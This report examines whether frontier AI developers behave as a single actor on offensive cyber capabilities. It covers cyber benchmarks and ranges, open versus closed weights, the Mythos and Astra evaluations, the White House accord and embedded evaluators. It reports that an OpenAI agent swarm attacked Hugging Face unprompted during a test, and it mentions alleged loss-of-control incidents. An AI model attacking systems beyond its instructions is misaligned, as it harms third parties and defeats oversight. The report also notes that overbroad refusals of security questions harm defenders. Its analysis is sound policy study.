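# Do frontier AI developers act as one? Their differences and the spread of offensive cyber capabilities

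## The developers, and what counts as an offensive cyber capability

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. This report covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on the American side, and Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent on the Chinese side. Journalists and legislators often call them "the labs", as if they all shared one policy and one set of motives. Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find software flaws, turn them into working attacks, or carry an attack through a network. The shorthand may be harmless on some subjects, but it is riskier on this one, because each developer has to decide whether to train for the skill, whom to sell it to, and whether to publish the model that has it.

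Hacking is also likely to be among the first fields that AI changes greatly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the work is entirely digital, so useful training data comes from ordinary operations, experiments, or models practising against each other.

### The ten developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on, and they sell their models rather differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people pay for the chatbot, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It also charges businesses and, since this year, advertisers. The company says advertising brings in $3 billion on an annual basis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026),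 and it is preparing models customised for newer markets such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, earns most of its money from businesses that pay per token (a small unit of text) to use its Claude models, and it also sells personal subscriptions (CNA, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). Rijo (2026) found no advertising business in the company's IPO filing (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

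xAI now trades as SpaceXAI. It sells its Grok models through coding tools and through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model; Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* gives the prices. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent are in another position, since each had a very large business before it had a language model. The last column of the table shows whether outsiders can download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

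| Developer | Models | Where the money comes from | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | Subscriptions, business use, some advertising | Flagships no; two smaller models yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | Business use, subscriptions | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini, Gemma | Its parent's advertising and cloud services | Gemini no; the smaller Gemma yes |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Advertising on its social networks | Llama yes |
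| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Grok | API, coding tools, subscriptions | Some older models |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Business contracts, API | Mostly yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Low-priced API; a hedge fund backs it | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Subscriptions, API | Mostly yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online retail, cloud services | Many, though not all |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Games, social media, advertising | Some |

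### The parts of a hacking skill

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a twenty-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is one of the oldest kinds of software flaw.

Vulnerability discovery means finding the missing check, perhaps among millions of lines of code. Exploit development means crafting an entry whose overflow helps an intruder, such as by crashing the program or, much worse, making it run the intruder's own instructions. The patch may be a single line that rejects long names. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also warns against conflating vulnerability discovery with exploit development.

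Offensive cyber capabilities also improve at different rates. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, and concluded that it was a large advance in exploit development. Epoch AI was much less sure about vulnerability discovery, because earlier models were already good at it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had reportedly scanned before, and raised four false alarms.

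A working exploit usually gives an intruder access to one machine, which seldom holds anything valuable. A multi-step attack includes scouting the target, getting in, moving between machines, maintaining access, and then stealing or destroying something. This takes persistence and careful tracking of details as much as cleverness. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February 2026 that AI could not yet carry out a whole attack unaided. AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and could not recover from simple errors without a human. Within months, however, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, recorded a model completing a long simulated attack by itself, though on an undefended network.

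### Why the same skills serve defenders

Someone who finds the missing length check can exploit it or fix it. Exploit development also has a defensive use. Security teams get too many false reports of flaws, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. Multi-step attack is used defensively in penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that had early access to Mythos Preview, claimed that frontier models did a year's worth of this testing in under three weeks. The figure deserves some caution because the company was describing its own project, but there is no doubt that models are used this way.

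To assess whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have a built-in advantage and nine that defenders do, asked how AI would change each, and found no single answer. Attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor everything that happens on it. The answer also depends heavily on who is attacking whom. National intelligence services, criminal gangs and teenagers with downloaded tools will not gain equally, and a small firm that cannot afford a security team is a very different target from a bank.

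A model that declines security questions also turns away people trying to patch their systems, and Bengio and colleagues count this harm to defenders as a drawback of overly broad restrictions. Defenders are already at a disadvantage because a hospital or a power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before installing it, whereas a criminal can just try things. A developer cannot release the defensive skill without the offensive one, but it can choose what it trains, what the model refuses, and who gets the model.

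### How a skill enters a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, code and other material, which takes weeks or months and gives it broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as expert security work or polite refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Bengio and colleagues note that this suits tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code. Exploits are checkable in a similar way, since they either work or don't. A model can therefore pick up a hacking skill from public code during pretraining, from general programming practice, or from deliberate training in that skill, and a developer that wants less of it has different options in each case.

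### Open and closed weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines that it controls or licenses, and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. Open-weight does not quite mean open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with licence restrictions and without their training code. One company can do both, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released two open-weight models, its first since 2019, and kept its flagship models closed.

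Openness has advantages, some of them for security. A company can run the model on its own computers without sending its source code to a third party, and outside researchers can study the model closely enough to find its faults.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. A closed model typically has several layers of protection: training that teaches it to refuse, separate filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that lets the developer ban an account. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a downloaded copy. The learned refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but anyone with the means can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, on examples of compliance.

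Developers have tried to build models that resist such retraining, but Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how well those methods hold up against real attackers. Removing harmful material before training works better than adding protections afterwards, by a factor of ten in one comparison. But it can also remove knowledge that honest users need, and in cybersecurity the harmful material and the useful knowledge overlap almost completely. Developers also can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but the copies on private machines remain.

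Closed weights offer these protections only while nobody steals them. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### What the tests measure

Capture-the-flag tasks hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The tasks are easy to sort by difficulty. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has a set that runs from tasks for non-experts up to expert level. The institute says that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation. Success at one level is also a poor predictor of success at the next. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a contest aimed at high-school students but then solved nothing in a professional one.

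Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, for instance, uses 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. With the normal protections switched on, the model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control it gains. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws and switches the protections off. Because the model gets a description of the flaw, a high score doesn't show whether it could have found that flaw unaided.

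The top of the scale can also mislead. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the software flaws in its tasks permit the required result, so a model that levels off at 65% may have solved everything solvable. When two models are both near this limit, their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview.

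By June 2026, leading models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch counted real flaws instead. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, just after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. This increase does not prove that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

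Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks, and a model is scored on how far it gets through an attack. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, but they have no security staff defending the network, and the model loses no points for setting off alarms. The institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access. In the same evaluation, the model could not complete a second range, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result does not show how well it can attack industrial systems.

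Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The AI Security Institute reports average performance per attempt, while OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts on its internal ranges and counts a pass if any of them succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten would score 10% by the per-attempt method and about 81% with 16 attempts. Both scores are valid, because a patient attacker may well get 16 attempts, while one who must not be noticed may get one. The token budget also affects scores. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a low score from a small budget may only mean that the tester stopped early.

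Comparing developers' published figures is therefore risky even when they describe the same kind of test, and the companies differ more than their figures do. If they differ in ways that matter for hacking skill, a forecast or rule built for "the labs" may fit none of them. A law that tells "the labs" to cut off abusive accounts would affect Anthropic but not a downloaded DeepSeek model. A forecast based on OpenAI's plans to sell security models may not apply to Meta, which depends on advertising revenue.

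## What it would mean for the developers to act as one

People who speak of "the labs" usually assume that anyone who knows one frontier developer's policy and motives can roughly predict what the others will do. This single-actor assumption requires correlated behaviour, which means that the developers make similar choices more often than they would if each decided independently. They could do this without any agreement, just as drivers stop at the same red light without agreeing to.

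### Four ways to look alike

Suppose two developers announce, a few days apart, that they will each keep their best hacking model away from the public. They may have agreed with each other to do so. They may have reacted separately to the same pressure, such as an alarming test result or the threat of a new law. One may have copied the other, or it may be a coincidence.

Developers can act alike for different reasons, which lead to different forecasts. If they have an agreement, they will act alike until one of them breaks it. If they are under the same pressure, they will do so until it eases for one of them. If one is imitating another, it will probably copy the leader's next change too, even if that change is a bad one. If the similarity is a coincidence, it doesn't help predict what they will do next.

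An agreement usually leaves evidence, such as a written text, a series of meetings, or someone assigned to check compliance. The most telling evidence is a company accepting a disadvantage that would make no sense unless it expected its rivals to accept it too.

Showing that developers responded to a shared pressure requires identifying a cause that came before both decisions and, preferably, a developer it did not affect. If the pressure comes from having a dangerously capable model, a developer without one should carry on as before, however closely it watches its rivals. Plans that a company drew up before its rival's announcement also suggest a shared pressure.

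When one developer acts after another, the order alone is weak evidence of imitation, because one of them would go first even if they decided independently. The evidence is stronger if the second developer had made no preparations before the first one acted, or if it copied a detail it had no reason of its own to choose. Sometimes the second developer admits that it followed the first.

Developers that act independently can easily appear to act together. Suppose that five developers each restrict one model at a random time within the same 26 weeks, independently of one another. The probability that no two restrictions fall within a week of each other is (1 − 4/26)^5, or about 0.43, so there is about a 57% chance that at least one pair will. For two developers named in advance, the chance is only about 7.5%. The higher figure is the relevant one because observers generally notice the pair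 afterwards. Closeness in time is therefore weak evidence of coordination.

### A company is not one mind either

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They probably would not have written it if their employers were already doing what it asked. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he made pacing the frontier the goal of a three-step plan and linked to the letter's website. Because Amodei leads Anthropic, the employees' slogan was by then close to company policy there.

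The letter may not have changed Amodei's mind. He gives two other reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Still, anyone who took Anthropic's official statements in July as the whole of its thinking would have missed an argument already under way in the industry.

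OpenAI is no more uniform. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside the company for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman made a pledge on X about outside evaluators, and later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. In November the company concluded contracts with narrower terms than Altman's pledge. A forecaster therefore has to decide whose words represent OpenAI's position, and two companies can hardly share a policy if each doesn't yet have one of its own.

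### The argument for treating them as one

The case for treating the developers as one actor is that they use the same methods, face the same competition, and draw on the same pool of staff and capital, so they will behave the same way.

The claim about methods is largely true. Nearly all of the developers train the same kind of neural network, a transformer, on much of the same public text, and these similar methods give similar results. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that researchers in early 2025 had forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would be 87% a year later. At the start of 2026, the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80%. The test covers general programming, but Meserole sees a similarly steady trend in finding software flaws.

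Shared methods are a much better guide to what a company can build than to whom it will give the result. No difference in network design explains why Meta published Llama's weights and Anthropic keeps Claude's private. The methods may also be diverging, since secrecy about research makes it hard for developers to converge on the same techniques and for outsiders to tell whether they have.

The claim about competition is that any developer that stays at the frontier will maximise profit, whatever its founding documents promised. The argument is that frontier models cost so much that only giant technology companies and large investors can pay for them, and these backers expect a return, so a developer that puts caution ahead of revenue will lose its funding and fall behind. This is a good reason to distrust promises that would cost a company a lot of money, but it shows only that the developers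 want the same thing. Companies with the same goal often pursue it differently, as when some airlines sell luxury and others sell low fares. Meta makes its money from advertising and can afford to give away a model that its rivals charge for, whereas Anthropic would be giving away its main product.

A shared labour market might make companies more alike, and Amodei (2026) gives a first-hand account of how in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general idea a "Race to the Top".

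Amodei has an interest in presenting his own company as a good influence, but the mechanism is plausible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz generally likes it but thinks it could misfire. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

A bigger problem with inferring shared conduct from shared staff is that a common labour market can make companies less alike. If engineers who care about a practice join the company that has it, and the others go elsewhere, the market sorts them by opinion. The developers also don't all hire from the same pool. The Chinese developers recruit mostly in China, and DeepSeek's money comes from a hedge fund.

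Even if all three claims were true, the developers would still hold different positions in the race. A leader has reason to guard its best model, while a trailing company may do better by giving its model away to win users, so the same competition leads them to act in opposite ways. The single-actor assumption therefore works better for predicting what models will be able to do, and roughly when, than for predicting who will get to use them.

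### Why it matters whether their choices are linked

Suppose six developers each have a model with some dangerous capability, and each will release it with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 0.47. If they always make the same choice, the chance is only 0.1, but if one releases its model, all six do.

The six developers probably fall somewhere between sharing a single decision and deciding separately. A simple way to model this is to assume that each happens half the time.

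| How the six decide | At least one releases | All six release | Average number of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 47% | One in a million | 0.6 |
| Half and half | 28% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Always alike | 10% | 10% | 0.6 |

The average number of releases is the same in every row, so whether correlation makes the world safer depends on how harm builds up. If the first release does nearly all the damage, as it might with an open-weight model, it is much better for the developers to make the same choice. If each release adds an equal amount of harm, correlation makes no difference on average. Independence is better if harm is especially severe when all the developers release at once, perhaps because defenders can cope with one new threat at a time but not with six.

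Assuming equal probabilities is also a simplification. If five developers each have a probability of 0.05 and the sixth has 0.35, the average is still 0.1, and the chance of at least one independent release rises only from 47% to 50%. Persuading the sixth developer not to release would lower that chance to 23%, while eliminating the risk from one of the other five would lower it only to 47%. An analyst who knows only the average across developers cannot tell which one poses the most risk.

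A common argument on AI safety forums is that the world is lucky that developers are so similar. If four companies build the same kind of system, a catastrophe happens only if that kind is dangerous enough. If they build four different kinds, it happens if any one of them is. A shared design also gives researchers only one kind of system to study. This argument applies the table's arithmetic to technology instead of decisions, and it has the same weakness. If the shared design has a fault, every company's system has it, and no differently built model is available to fall back on.

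*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why independent decisions can go wrong even when everyone means well. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which makes it public. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. That member is often the one who has made the largest mistake, and the problem gets worse as the group grows.

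An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1, so release is a mistake, and six developers each estimate that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 65%. If the other five copy the first one's decision, the chance falls to about 16%. If all six average their estimates before anyone acts, it falls below 1%.

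Developers would act identically whether they copied one another or conferred, but conferring is far safer here, so it matters in practice which of the four explanations is true. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that members of a group counter the unilateralist's curse by sharing their information and reasoning, discounting their own optimism when no one else shares it, or deferring to the group's decision.

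Two things limit how far this carries over to AI companies. Averaging estimates removes only the errors that differ from one company to the next, so if all six rely on the same flawed test, they will all be confident in the same wrong answer. The curse also assumes good intentions. Sharing estimates won't stop a developer from releasing a model it knows is dangerous because it needs the revenue.

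### The test case of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies. Within days, OpenAI was reported to be preparing a model with advanced cyber skills that it would also offer only to a small group. The press treated this as imitation, as in The Decoder's article *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*.

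But the same article notes that OpenAI had begun a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February, which gave participants particularly powerful models for defensive work and $10 million in usage credits. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, four months before Anthropic's decision, had already announced that the company would soon try giving qualifying defenders tiered access to its models' strongest capabilities. If anyone copied the general idea of restricting a cyber model to vetted users, the dates show that Anthropic could have copied it from OpenAI.

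OpenAI may still have imitated Anthropic in a narrower respect, by withholding a whole model from everyone except vetted users. That is a stronger step than giving vetted users extra capability, and Anthropic may have made it easier to take. The first company to hold back a model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't, and that risk is smaller for the second company.

Shared pressure explains more. OpenAI's best score on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and OpenAI wrote in December that it was planning as though each new model might reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Meserole's testimony describes both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as general-purpose models with extraordinary cyber skills. Two companies with similar models thus faced the same decision about release at about the same time. A rival that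 freely released an equally capable model would count against this explanation.

Agreement is harder to rule out completely. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI says it works through the forum with other developers on a shared understanding of how attackers might misuse their models. Such conversations could lead two companies to the same conclusion without any deal about releases, and there is no public sign of one. The two announcements could easily have fallen in the same week by coincidence, but coincidence would not explain the decision to restrict, which OpenAI had been preparing since the previous year.

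The most likely account is that similar models led both companies towards restriction, and that Anthropic's example affected how far OpenAI went.

### The agreements that do exist

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is the oldest of the joint arrangements. It is an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. In June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that all six members had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluation.

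The Forum, as Meserole describes it, lets members pool information, which is the most useful kind of coordination in the example of the six estimates. Meserole doesn't mention any power to delay a release or limit what a member trains. Antitrust law restricts even the sharing of information between competitors, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what it allows.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a more ambitious plan with three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for other companies. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which needs cooperation from rivals and probably governments. The third is coordination with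 authoritarian states. Anthropic could promise only the first step by itself, and that step does not slow progress. Amodei's argument for starting there is that a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can verify it.

Altman backed the idea and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a clear case of imitation, since Altman named whose lead he was following. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer following Musk's version would keep building more capable models but not release them, whereas Amodei wants developers to slow the building itself.

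Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented on 15 September, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was claiming that a company could be careful by itself. He might be right if every developer were equally careful, but the unilateralist's curse describes groups in which each member thinks it is being careful.

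Two weeks later Zuckerberg and Amodei signed the same document. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, also has the signatures of Musk, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including in cybersecurity, and keep it from hacking into systems unintentionally;
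- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this.

None of the accord is legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also promised to meet regularly and work out common standards, but they did not choose a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor to apply its own test.

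The accord also contains no promise to slow down, which helps to explain how Zuckerberg could sign it. Six companies agreed to the text because it left out the points they disagreed about. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that every major American lab had committed to controls and audits.

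The Forum and the accord also have different members. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, though their leaders or founders attended the meeting. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not members of the Forum in June. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are in both. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, which account for most of the capable open-weight models, are in neither.

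### Have the developers kept their promises?

In mid-October Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their access to those systems is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms as Anthropic described them. The company cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

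Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR was at the highest. SecureBio, which reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, was at the lowest, where an evaluator needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own terms. The table compares these agreements with METR's position at Anthropic. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

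| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information |
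| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

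Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the evaluators' own terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers the work of METR and Goodfire. Most of the limits appear in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a hostile account from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI or the evaluators published most of these limits themselves, so the lawsuit is a reason to discount the article's tone more than its facts.

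Other critics reached the same conclusion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Such access is hard to call employee-like. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

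The pilot does go well beyond what came before. METR staff and another researcher had a total of six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research has four months, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to meet than the pledge because it requires an independent evaluator but not one with an employee's access.

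By November there were several possible reasons for OpenAI's conduct. Altman had promised to match Anthropic, and the company had signed the accord. California had also just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its AI systems. Imitation explains the original pledge well, but it is a weaker explanation for a programme that OpenAI linked to a different promise and ran on different terms.

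Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in its negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. It still excludes model architecture, and Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised. But under the same pressure, and after nearly the same pledge, Anthropic agreed to let METR publish without approval, while OpenAI arranged a set of narrower, time-limited projects.

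It is harder to tell whether Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have kept to the accord. There is no common auditor or agreed test, so each company can decide for itself what counts as compliance.

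## How their written safety policies differ on cyber risk

All six companies that signed the White House accord had already published their own safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR proposed the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None came from a Chinese developer.

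Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must respond in a stated way. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions METR compared in December 2025, and newer ones may differ.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Who decides | What must follow | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yes at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
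| Anthropic | None in the 2025 policy, and no sign of one since | No cyber level to decide on; the chief executive and board can veto major capability advances | Testing, and a record of notable results | Since February 2026, not if a rival has released a comparable model |
| Google DeepMind | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The company | Tighter security for the weights and limits on deployment | Under some conditions |
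| Meta | Three outcomes: takeover of a well-protected company network, exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, or mass fraud | The company | Measures that depend on whether the risk is moderate, high or critical | Yes, if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| xAI | No fixed level; outside tests put its models below a human professional | The company | Reliance on the model's refusals | No such condition |

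xAI's entry is odd because the company likes numbers more than most. For biology and chemistry, its framework requires models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. For hacking, it had no equivalent figure and said it was still looking for steps in an attack that it could reliably block.

### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

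A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical systems. Hardened systems are ones whose owners have added extra protections. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

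OpenAI starts by running automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Each test has a preset warning score, and the panel weighs these scores alongside other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed a level or ask for deeper tests. It then judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

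OpenAI needs safeguards against theft while it develops a High model, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends.

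*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, called the framework's High level vague and its Critical level extremely high. It pointed out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything, and that the High level might miss this.

An OpenAI model reached the Critical level less than 17 months after the company published the framework. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and on 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is built on known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and found and exploited two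 unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence, but the definition still left room for judgement. It requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system. Another company might have read the definition more strictly and waited for more examples, or applied the label sooner as a precaution.

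OpenAI did act before it was sure that the Critical level had been reached. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that level and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and gave the Hugging Face attack as another reason for slowing down. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

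Development therefore slowed and partly stopped, but smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule about halting depends on when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards. None of the three announcements up to 1 September gives that date.

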